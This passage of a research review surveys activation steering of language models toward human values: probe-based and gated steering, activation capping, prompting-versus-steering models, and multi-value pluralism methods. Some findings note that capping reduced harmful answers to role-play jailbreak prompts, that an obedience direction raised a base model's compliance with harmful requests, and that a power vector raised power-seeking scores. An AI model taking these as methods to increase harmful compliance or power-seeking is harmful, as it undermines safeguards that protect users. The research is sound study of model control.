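Instead of a fixed strength, Jin and colleagues compute the smallest addition that makes the probe at least *P*₀ confident that the activation expresses the value:

ε = (ln(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − *w* · *h* − *b*) / ‖*w*‖

Here *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. If the probe's probability is already at least *P*₀, the addition is zero. Suppose the probe in the worked example has *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −1. For the activation (4, −3), *w* · *h* + *b* is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27 per cent. Jin and colleagues set *P*₀ to 0.92 for tradition in Llama 2 7B Chat. That probability corresponds to 2.44, so the addition in the example would be 2.44 + 1 = 3.44. They apply the formula to every token, in every layer where the probe is more than 90 per cent accurate, except the last five layers,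 where steering tended to make the text less fluent.

A separate, smaller language model acts as a gate. It scores how relevant the user's input is to the value, and the main model is steered only if the score exceeds a threshold. The thresholds for Llama 2 7B Chat range from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement, so the gate evidently needs separate tuning for each value.

To test the method, Jin and colleagues used 100 questions per value, such as whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more modern ones. Three people judged a sample of 100 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat for each of three methods:

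| Method | Answers that favour the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to hold the value | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| Controlled Value Vector Activation | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The ranges show the differences between the three judges. GPT-4o judged all the answers and agreed with the majority of the human judges 94 per cent of the time on whether an answer favoured the value. The method also had the highest success rates for most values in eight other models, all instruct models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Results for power were weaker with this method and the others.

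These are large improvements, but the test questions make steering easy. Each one names the value and what it conflicts with, so the results don't show whether a model steered towards tradition would answer differently about a topic like farm policy. GPT-4o also wrote the training texts and the test questions.

The gate preserves most of the model's score on general knowledge questions. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model scored 0.476 unsteered, 0.272 when steered without a gate, and 0.455 when steered with one. Random guessing would score 0.25, so without the gate the steered model lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing. The gate helps by turning steering off for such questions, so the score of 0.455 doesn't show that the model keeps its knowledge while steered. A question that involves both facts and values, such as whether a traditional remedy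 works, would turn steering on and could still get a worse answer.

### Activation capping

The gate looks at the user's input. Activation capping looks at the activation itself, and changes it only when its projection onto a direction falls below a threshold. Lu and colleagues used it to keep instruct models near the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. If the projection *h* · *v* is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to τ. In the worked example, τ is 2 and *v* is the tradition direction. The activation (4, −3) has a projection of 0, so it becomes (5.2, −1.4), which has a projection of 2. The activation (7, 1) has a projection of 5, so it stays the same.

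Lu and colleagues set the threshold from the projections of 912,000 responses that the models gave as themselves or in other roles. They tried four thresholds, and the best was the 25th percentile, which a quarter of the projections fell below. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 harmful requests, each with a prompt that told the model to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, such prompts had produced harmful responses 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, so roughly a quarter to a third of responses would still be harmful. It didn't lower performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues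 chose the best settings using the same requests and benchmarks, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new ones.

The formula would also work with a value direction. For example, it would keep a model's concern for tradition from falling below a certain level, without adding more when that concern is already high. But the Assistant Axis isn't a value direction, so this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

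### What changes for a base model

Making a vector from a base model is fairly easy when the model only has to process texts that someone else has written, as in Abootorabi and colleagues' method. A method that relies on the model's own answers needs more adaptation. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used character descriptions in place of instructions.

The vector can also come from a different model than the one it is added to. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes taking vectors from an instruct model trained to behave badly and adding them to the original instruct model. Panickssery and colleagues made vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat version, where they worked well, especially between layers 10 and 15. For the behaviours they tested, the base model already had directions that still worked after post-training. This doesn't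 show that the same vectors would steer the base model.

Testing is harder, since a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Abootorabi and colleagues avoided this by supplying both answers and comparing their probabilities, which gives precise numbers but does not show what the model would write. Turner and colleagues instead let GPT-2 XL, a base model, continue a neutral opening while steering it with a vector for weddings, then classified the results. With the vector added at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. That layer was the sixth of 48, much earlier than the best layers for the behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, perhaps because a topic is simpler than a behaviour.

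Turner and colleagues also used a test that suits base models particularly well, because it measures text prediction, which is what they are trained to do. They took 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings, and measured how well GPT-2 XL predicted each sentence. Adding the wedding vector improved its predictions of sentences about weddings and left its predictions of unrelated sentences about as good as before. Researchers could test value orientations the same way, without instructions, answer letters or a second model as judge. A base model steered towards tradition should become better at predicting what traditionalists write about subjects that the vector's texts didn't cover, and its predictions of reformers' writing on the same subjects shouldn't improve as much.

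Adding a vector at a fixed strength may also affect base models less evenly. Aparin and Gaintseva found that when the models wrote freely, activation lengths in the later layers varied more in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B than in most of the instruct models. The same vector would therefore turn some tokens' activations much further than others. Steering can also have a smaller effect on base models. Inference-time intervention raised the combined score for true and informative answers by 12 points in LLaMA 7B, but by 33 points in Alpaca and 23 in Vicuna, two instruct models built on LLaMA. Both had learned to answer questions, so changing their activations may affect their answers more directly.

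## Do steering and prompting select an orientation in the same way?

A user can get a traditionalist's answers from a model by asking for them or showing it examples, and a researcher can get them by adding a steering vector. If prompting and steering change the same thing inside the model, findings about one should help predict the other's effects. Bigelow and colleagues argue that both change the probability the model assigns to a persona being the writer. In their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence for the persona, while steering changes the persona's odds before any evidence.

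### Adding evidence to prior odds

The two-way version of the mixture formula multiplies a persona's prior odds by how much likelier the prompt is under that persona than otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the prompt = log prior odds + evidence from the prompt

Each example in the prompt is a question followed by the answer the persona would give. If every example were equally informative, ten examples would supply ten times as much evidence as one. But earlier studies had found that a model's error on the next example falls as a power of the number it has already seen, so later examples have less to teach it. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the *n*th example add *A*/*n*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Over *N* examples this comes to approximately

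*A*/1^α + *A*/2^α + … + *A*/*N*^α ≈ γ · *N*^(1−α), where γ = *A*/(1 − α)

When α is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to get twice the evidence.

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a linear probe can read the persona's log-odds off an activation *h* as *w* · *h* + *c*. Steering with strength *m* along a direction *d* changes *h* to *h* + *m* · *d*, which raises the probe's reading by *m* · (*w* · *d*). Writing *a* for *w* · *d* and *b* for the log prior odds gives the full formula:

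log-odds = *b* + *a* · *m* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior odds because the steering term is the same for every prompt. But the total would be the same if we described steering as evidence that is always present.

### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Take a persona with a prior probability of 0.02. Its odds are 0.02 to 0.98, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is −3.89. Steering then adds 2 to the log-odds, and a set of examples adds 4:

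| Intervention | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.89 | 0.02 |
| Steering | −1.89 | 0.13 |
| Examples | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Both | 2.11 | 0.89 |

The same steering raises the probability by 0.11 without the examples and by 0.36 with them. It adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases, but a given change in log-odds moves the probability most when it is near one half. A further shift of 2 would only raise it from 0.89 to 0.98. Someone who increases the strength in equal steps would see the probability barely change, then rise quickly, then barely change again. This could look like a switch between separate value systems even if the underlying quantity rose smoothly.

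The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes likelier than not:

*N*\* = (−(*a* · *m* + *b*) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the persona in the table needs 16 examples without steering and only 4 with it.

### How well the formula predicts answers

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of them, so a general tendency to agree would not help. They put between 0 and 128 example answers in the prompt and steered with contrastive activation addition in one layer. They combined 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths and, for each combination, averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sets of examples.

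They then fitted the formula's four constants while leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, and predicted the results at the strengths left out. For five personas that the model rarely adopts by default, such as someone who believes life has no meaning, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For personas that the model adopts readily, including people interested in science or music and people who want to make allies, the correlation was 0.87. It may be lower because the model starts close to these personas' answers, which leaves less variation to predict. The formula did about as well on the five main personas in instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and reached a correlation of 0.98 in a test on Llama 3.1 70B.

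A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy because the omitted strengths were close to ones used for fitting. Many smooth S-shaped curves would have predicted them well. A harder test of whether the two effects add would be to fit the steering term on data without examples and the example term on data without steering, then predict the results for every combination of the two.

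The formula also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. At large strengths, the probability drifted towards 0.5 even with many examples in the prompt, so the model was in effect guessing. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, another instruct model.

The biggest limitation for value orientations is that the model gave one-word answers. The formula equates the probability of the persona with the probability of its answer, which assumes that everyone with the persona would give that answer and nobody else would. The test therefore shows that more steering can make up for fewer examples, and vice versa, on yes-or-no questions, but not that the two would produce the same essay.

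A side experiment suggests that steering and prompting might not select an orientation in the same way. When Bigelow and colleagues made the steering vector from questions that followed an example instead of from questions alone, the new vector was much less similar to the original and steered less well when scaled to the same length. They have no explanation for this, but it means that adding an example to the prompt changes how the model represents the difference between the persona's answer and the opposite one.

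### Values expressed with and without a request

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim, Kong and Jo directly compared the activations behind the two kinds of behaviour. They collected 26,334 questions relevant to Schwartz's ten values from real conversations between people and chatbots. Their main models, instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, answered the questions once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value, drawn from 500 wordings.

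GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers in each condition by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of each answer and took the difference in means between the two groups. This gave two vectors per value, one unprompted and one prompted.

The two vectors for a value pointed in partly similar directions. To find out what was specific to each, Han and colleagues removed the part of one vector, *u*, that lies along the other, *v*:

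remainder = *u* − ((*u* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)) · *v*

For example, if the prompted vector *u* is (3, 4) and the unprompted vector *v* is (5, 0), then *u* · *v* is 15 and *v* · *v* is 25. Their ratio is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6*v* from *u* leaves (0, 4), which is at a right angle to *v*.

They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both original vectors and both remainders, and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. The model answered either on the questionnaire's six-point scale or in its own words, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10. These are the average changes over the ten values:

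| Vector added | Six-point scale | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Remainder of the unprompted vector | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Remainder of the prompted vector | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the six-point scale, the prompted vector kept most of its effect after the part it shared with the unprompted vector was removed. But when the model answered in its own words, removing the shared part left each vector with about half its effect, and what remained of the prompted vector was hardly stronger than what remained of the unprompted one. The prompted vector's extra strength may therefore have more to do with making the model choose the requested option than with making it express the value.

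The prompted and unprompted vectors also affected behaviour outside the questionnaire. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of power-seeking and ethical violations in text-based games, the unprompted power vector raised the model's power-seeking score by 6.6 per cent and the prompted one raised it by 11.3 per cent. Each benevolence vector lowered the score by about 3 per cent.

### Shared meaning, variety and obedience

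Han and colleagues concluded that the part common to both vectors represents the value itself. They sorted neurons by whether their output pointed along the shared direction or along the contrast between the two vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, amplifying the shared neurons raised the questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.39 for neurons specific to the unprompted vector and 0.86 for those specific to the prompted one. The match with Schwartz's circle also comes from the shared directions, since the contrast directions didn't show it.

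Descriptions of what the neurons respond to are less convincing. Only 5 to 9 per cent of the selected neurons had automated descriptions recognisably related to values, and many of the rest seemed to respond to common words such as "the" and "and".

The part specific to the unprompted vector made the model's answers more varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences in the output was 0.40 with this part and 0.20 with the part specific to the prompted vector, although the full vectors differed much less (0.36 unprompted and 0.34 prompted). When Han and colleagues steered towards achievement, frequent words with the unprompted vector included "work" and "project", while those with the prompted vector included "achievement", "growth" and "goals".

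The part specific to prompting was much the same for every value. Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted vector from the matching prompted one and compared the ten differences. Their average cosine similarity was 0.476, which is high for a space with 3,584 dimensions. Adding the average difference made models follow instructions more closely, even when the instructions were unrelated to values. For example, the models got better at using the requested grammatical gender in translations. Steering gave almost no improvement on strict data formats, which the models seemed unable to produce reliably.

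The way Han and colleagues made the vectors may explain part of these findings. In the prompted condition, they always instructed the model to prioritise the value, so many of the answers that didn't express it were failures to follow the instruction. Subtracting their average would add obedience to the prompted vector for every value. The obedience direction could still be real, but a different contrast might have left less of it in the value vectors.

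Topic may have had more influence in the unprompted condition, where the question largely determines which values come up. For instance, an answer about how to get a higher salary counted as expressing achievement, while one about how to stop judging oneself by productivity did not. The unprompted vector could therefore contain more of the topics that go with a value. Some of the neurons specific to unprompted universalism, for example, respond to climate change. Including these topics would also make the output more varied. Researchers could control for topic by sampling many answers to the same question and comparing those that express the value with those that don't.

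*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the choice of source activations strongly affects how well steering works in three instruct models, even when everything else about the steering stays the same. The best vectors came from activations recorded when a model was about to produce the desired behaviour. The presence of that behaviour in the source text alone did not explain a vector's success. Two vectors for the same value can therefore differ because of where researchers measured the activations, as well as how the model came to express the value.

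### Do the two accounts agree?

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Bigelow and colleagues predict the probability of one answer, which two interventions can raise through partly different activations. Their formula would work equally well whether the examples and the vector used the same direction or different ones, as long as their effects on the log-odds were additive.

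The studies also used different kinds of prompt. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model examples but did not instruct it to adopt the persona, so obedience to instructions may have played little part in their results. The formula could treat an instruction as a fixed amount of evidence, but nobody has shown that instructions behave that way.

The finding about obedience suggests a case in which the effects of prompting and steering might not simply add. Suppose an instruction to prioritise tradition adds 3 to the log-odds and a steering vector adds 1 by itself. The formula predicts that together they add 4. If the vector also increases the instruction's effect by half, the total would be 3 × 1.5 + 1, or 5.5. Researchers could test this by combining an instruction with each of Han and colleagues' two vectors. The combined effect should exceed the sum of the separate effects by more with the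 prompted vector than with the unprompted one.

### What a prompt does from word to word

In longer texts, prompts and steering vectors also differ in how evenly they affect the tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had instruct models write answers under a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy. To measure the prompt's effect on each token, they ran the same answers through the model without that request and subtracted these activations from the original ones. The prompt had changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to each.

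They then trained a method to imitate the prompt. It changes each activation *h* to

*h* + α · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *z*

where *z* is a steering vector, α is the overall strength, and *w* and *b* are learned numbers that determine how much of the vector each token gets. In the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B, applying this in every layer brought the activations closer to those under the original prompt, from the tenth layer on, than another prompt with the same meaning did. So on the traits they tested, a single direction per layer can reproduce most of what a prompt does. On formatting instructions it often couldn't.

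Adding a constant vector at one layer at first left the activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. A few layers later, they were closer than without steering, which suggests that the later layers partly redistribute the change to the tokens where a prompt would have made it. This helps explain how a constant vector and a prompt can have similar effects on the final answer.

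Steering may not have to continue throughout the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The match is exact only for some of the later tokens that attend to the changed token. For the others, the error can grow as their activations differ more from those of the exactly matched tokens. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. The proof covers a single layer and holds the rest of the text fixed, so it doesn't show that a vector can replace a prompt in the whole model.

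Zhu and Zhu also tested brief steering on four models and five tasks. They added existing steering vectors only for a short stretch, beginning at the last token of the prompt. Steering just one token often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general abilities. Sometimes the effect appeared only after a long stretch of reasoning. Brief steering can evidently influence text the model writes much later, as an instruction at the start of a conversation can.

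### Which works better?

The best-known comparison favours prompting by a wide margin. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B include 500 different concepts in their answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on any of them scores 0:

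| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and describe the features, the autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original comparison, still well below prompting.

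AxBench provides less evidence about values than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A value orientation should affect how a model weighs considerations against each other, which is quite different from whether it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, one of their examples.

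Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether the level of detail matters. They used instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and set targets at three levels. For personality, a broad target might be to express autonomy, a more specific one to express it through self-directed choices, and the most specific to use the word "self-authored". The score again combines success with relevance and fluency, this time from 0 to 4. These are the personality results, averaged over the three models:

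| Target | Instruction | Instruction with three examples | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 2.74 | 3.17 | 2.82 |
| Way of expressing it | 3.02 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Exact wording | 3.28 | 3.49 | 0.07 |

A simple steering vector did as well as an instruction on the first two kinds of target, which most resemble values, but failed on exact wording. Adding three examples to the instruction put prompting ahead again. This fits the belief model, in which examples provide further evidence for a persona. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each target on separate questions, while the instruction had no comparable setting to adjust.

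Steering can also beat prompting when researchers train it to imitate prompts. On two of AxBench's test sets, Heyman and Vandeputte's method scored 0.871 and 1.120, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, though its answers in the first set became noticeably less relevant to the request. They also tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up) in three instruct models, setting every method to produce text about as coherent as prompting did. Out of 100, ordinary difference-in-means steering scored 29 to 35, prompting 72 to 96 and their method 84 to 96.

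Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt in every layer also scored 84 to 96, so most of that improvement doesn't come from varying the strength between tokens. Varying the strength made a clearer difference when the researchers steered only one layer, raising scores by 9 to 25 points. The method learns only from answers in which the prompt succeeded, which is probably how it can do better than the prompt. It also means that someone first has to find a prompt that works.

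For Schwartz's values, Jin and colleagues' gated method beat prompting by a wide margin in Llama 2 7B Chat, but their questions named the conflicting values. Which method works better evidently depends on the target, the prompt and how much training went into the vector.

The two methods can also be combined, as the belief model predicts. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections, on four instruct models. The instruct version of Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7 per cent of the instructions with a prompt alone. Adding single-layer steering raised this to 93.1 per cent and left the text about as coherent as before. In some other models, it made the text less coherent.

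### Base models

Prompting could do worse in base models, which often don't follow instructions. A fairer comparison would put a set of answers in the base model's prompt, such as those Mahbub and colleagues chose for coherence, then make a steering vector from the same answers and test both methods on new questions.

Han and colleagues tested one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, but only for obedience. Given harmful requests and a prompt that encouraged compliance, the model complied 89 per cent of the time without steering. Adding the part specific to prompted values raised this to 97 per cent, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered it to 74 per cent. A direction that affects obedience therefore doesn't depend entirely on instruction tuning. This isn't very surprising, because pre-training text contains plenty of people doing what they are told. The test didn't measure values, so it doesn't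 show whether values expressed with and without a request share a direction in the base model.

The belief model should be easier to carry over to base models, because it uses examples, which base models can continue without following instructions. Fitting it to the base and instruct versions of the same model would also help answer an earlier question about post-training. If post-training only changes which persona the model adopts by default, the prior term *b* should differ between the two versions, but the effects of examples and steering should stay about the same. If post-training also makes a persona harder to reach, the examples or the steering vector should have less effect in the instruct version. After one-sided training, Dierking and colleagues' models would probably show the second pattern, at least on multiple-choice questions, because they stopped responding to requests for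 the opposite view.

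## Can one model be steered to serve several values at once?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her father that he is dying. She thinks he has a right to know and to decide how to spend his last months. Her brothers want to follow the family's custom of giving such news to relatives but not to the patient. In Schwartz's terms, self-direction conflicts with tradition. A single steering vector would push the answer towards one of these values.

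A system meant to serve both must also work out which values matter to the question and how much weight to give each. It then has to either commit to one answer or present several.

### A separate answer for each value

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates these choices. It starts from 31 values: Schwartz's ten, six cultural dimensions, seven moral theories, four values from non-Western traditions (face, karma, honour and spirituality) and four items from AI safety research, including truthfulness and harmfulness. It scores each value's relevance to the question using a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then keeps the top six. For a question about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, it picked benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The benchmark's list for this question includes environmental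 protection and property rights, which aren't among the 31 values by name.

Next, a steered model writes six comments on the question, one for each value. For each comment, VISPA adds only that value's vector, using Jin and colleagues' method of adding just enough for a linear probe to detect the value with high confidence. This avoids combining conflicting vectors, which Zheng and colleagues say makes the text unstable and dilutes the values.

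A second model reads the comments and produces the final answer. Its task depends on the kind of pluralism:

- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all six comments.
- For steerable pluralism, it gets only the comment that best matches the requested value, as a reference.
- For distributional pluralism, VISPA works out from each comment how likely each answer option is, then averages the six results.

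Zheng and colleagues tested this on VITAL, a benchmark of health questions, using only instruct models. The table shows results with Llama 3 8B as the steered model. "Coverage" is the percentage of the values listed for a situation that the answer reflects, according to a classifier. "Accuracy" is how often the final model correctly classifies whether a given value supports a situation, opposes it or could do either. Ethos is a rival method that prompts a model to play several personas and combines their answers.

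| Final model | Coverage, unsteered | Coverage, Ethos | Coverage, VISPA | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 34.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 22.3 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 67.7 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 30.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.4 | 44.3 | 36.5 | 66.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.3 | 42.7 | 37.9 | 72.1 | 63.9 |
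| GPT-3.5 | 26.7 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 68.7 |

VISPA had the best coverage with five of the seven models, and Ethos had the best with both Qwen models. Two volunteers who compared answers to 100 situations also preferred VISPA to Ethos, by 55 to 15, with 30 ties.

The results for steerable pluralism are the weakest. The unsteered model did better than VISPA in 10 of 18 comparisons, counting a second set of questions and two newer models. One likely reason is that a capable final model has to rely on a comment from a smaller steered one. Some of VISPA's gains are also less impressive than they look. The unsteered Llama 2 13B scored 19.8 per cent, worse than guessing among three options, so it may have had trouble with the format. The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In a version with only Schwartz's ten values, replacing a multiple-choice prompt with a request for a comment raised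 VISPA's accuracy with Gemma 7B from 38.0 per cent, level with Ethos (37.8), to 50.1 per cent.

### Does it matter which values the system picks?

The choice of values made little difference to coverage. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the six relevant values with six random ones from the list, coverage fell by at most 4.9 points, and with Qwen 2.5 7B it rose slightly. Replacing the value vectors with random vectors lowered coverage far more, for example from 35.9 to 22.3 per cent with Llama 2 7B as the final model. So the value vectors contribute something that arbitrary changes to the activations don't, but the relevance scores add little.

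For distributional pluralism, with Llama 2 7B as the final model, VISPA reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.381 to 0.183. Using six random values instead reduced it to 0.279, about half the improvement. Across six final models, random values produced between 31 and 84 per cent of VISPA's improvement. They probably help because averaging several answers spreads the probability over more options, and people's answers are also spread out. VISPA gives its six values equal weight whatever the population, so it cannot represent a country where most people put tradition first.

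Comments based on six different values can also all take the same side. In one of the paper's examples, about wearing a mask to protect others from a virus, the comments appeal to security, benevolence, common sense, achievement, conformity and universalism, and all six favour the mask. None raises the objection from personal freedom, although self-direction is on the list of 31 values. Similarly, the woman in the dilemma could get six reasons to tell her father and none to follow her brothers' custom.

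### Measuring how strongly a text expresses a value

She might want an answer that gives a little weight to tradition and a lot to self-direction. To test whether a model can do this, researchers need a measure of how strongly a text expresses a value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for 32 values from four theories: Schwartz's values, moral foundations, the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, and human rights.

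They arranged most of these values in hierarchies. In Schwartz's theory, for instance, openness to change branches into values that include self-direction, which branches into freedom of thought and freedom of action. They also trained a model to give similar representations to texts about nearby branches.

To measure intensity, one could simply ask a language model for a score from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). But when Kim and colleagues tried this with several models, the models disagreed about whether the score should be positive or negative for 48 per cent of the texts. Comparisons were more reliable, so they asked models which of two texts supports a value more. They then found the intensities θ that best explain the choices under the formula

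P(text *i* beats text *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

If two texts' intensities differ by 1, the stronger text should win 73 per cent of comparisons. Kim and colleagues estimated intensities for up to 10,000 texts per value and rescaled them to run from −10 to 10. A judge model scores a new answer by ranking it among five of these texts, three times. The scores for the original texts differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average. Each value has its own scale, so a score of 5 for tradition doesn't represent the same intensity as a 5 for self-direction.

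### Steering to a chosen intensity

Kim and colleagues then tried to steer ten instruct models to four intensities of a value, mainly with prompts. The prompt told the model that it was a person who strongly (+2) or slightly (+1) values something, or who slightly (−1) or strongly (−2) rejects it. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 changed their answers the most, and Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 the least. Some of the resistance comes from safety training. Claude declined to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them.

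Some values also moved further than others. Hedonism scores rose on request but were hard to lower. Security scores mostly moved down, because they were already high by default. Conformity scores hardly moved in either direction when the prompt named the value. Models asked to reject conformity still scored 4.7 on it, but the score fell to −1.7 when they were asked to reject its two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others. Conformity's resistance to steering therefore depends partly on how the prompt describes it.

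When two values were similar, asking for twice as much of one as of the other changed the answers in about that ratio. When the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one at the other's expense. For example, when the prompt strongly rejected both conformity and hedonism, one often dropped sharply while the other barely fell or even rose.

Kim and colleagues also gave models targets for five values at once (+2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, in different orders). The value with the +2 target dominated, and the values with negative targets usually weakened without turning negative. Conformity could fall even when its target was positive, if universalism's target was +2. Similarly, a request to value self-direction strongly and tradition slightly could produce an answer that gives tradition less weight than if it had not been mentioned.

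These findings may not apply to activation steering. Kim and colleagues also tried steering vectors on Qwen3 32B, an instruct model, and report that the vectors gave only limited control over intensity.

### Why adding two vectors can fail

With steering vectors, the simplest way to serve two values in one answer is to add both vectors. If they have length 1 and strengths α₁ and α₂, the activation moves along the first direction by

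α₁ + α₂ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between them. The second term is zero only if the vectors are perpendicular. *ORBIT* (2026) reports cosines of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If the vectors for self-direction and tradition had similar cosines, these would be the results:

| Cosine | Strengths (self-direction, tradition) | Movement towards self-direction | Movement towards tradition |
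|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.46 | 1, 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| −0.45 | 1, 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| −0.45 | 1, 3 | −0.35 | 2.55 |

In the last row, the model moves away from self-direction even though the researcher adds a vector for it. Schwartz's circle predicts a cosine of −1 for values on opposite sides, and vectors with that cosine would cancel completely if added at equal strength.

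Raising both strengths to 1.82 would restore a movement of 1 along each direction when the cosine is −0.45. But the combined vector would then have a length of 1.91, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors, and larger additions are more likely to damage the text.

Another remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular first, by removing from the tradition vector the part that lies along self-direction. Adding both at strength 1 then moves the activation by 1 towards self-direction, but by only 0.35 along the original tradition direction, so the method favours the value whose vector is left unchanged. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends this step but acknowledges that it doesn't eliminate interference. When values really conflict, the step may also remove part of what the vector represents, since putting tradition first partly means giving less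 weight to personal choice.

Experiments with two vectors have had mixed results. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways of combining them, and each trait came out at least 15 per cent weaker. Often one trait dominated, and many answers were somewhat incoherent. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding vectors works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. Its vectors controlled the output language, conciseness and willingness to answer harmful requests. A model can answer in German and still be just as concise, but self-direction and tradition are harder to combine because they lead to different answers.

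### Steering only some of the words

Instead of adding every vector to every token, a system can decide token by token which vectors to use. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, replace each activation *h* in the question with

*h* + *G*₁(*h*) · *v*₁ + *G*₂(*h*) · *v*₂ + …

Each *G* is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its vector is applied to the token. In "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the word "harmed" presupposes an answer, so the gate for reducing bias should open there and stay nearly shut at "the". During training, penalties keep most gates shut, discourage changes to activations that are already satisfactory, and push the vectors towards perpendicular directions. After steering, the method restores each activation to its original length.

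Nguyen and colleagues trained the vectors and gates together for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. They list Llama 3.1 8B separately from its chat version, so it is presumably the base model. Its accuracy rose from 49.9 to 61.9 per cent on the truthfulness questions, from 48.1 to 57.6 on toxicity and from 51.8 to 60.3 on bias. The best other steering method reached 58.6, 54.7 and 58.1 respectively. The gains for the chat version were similar.

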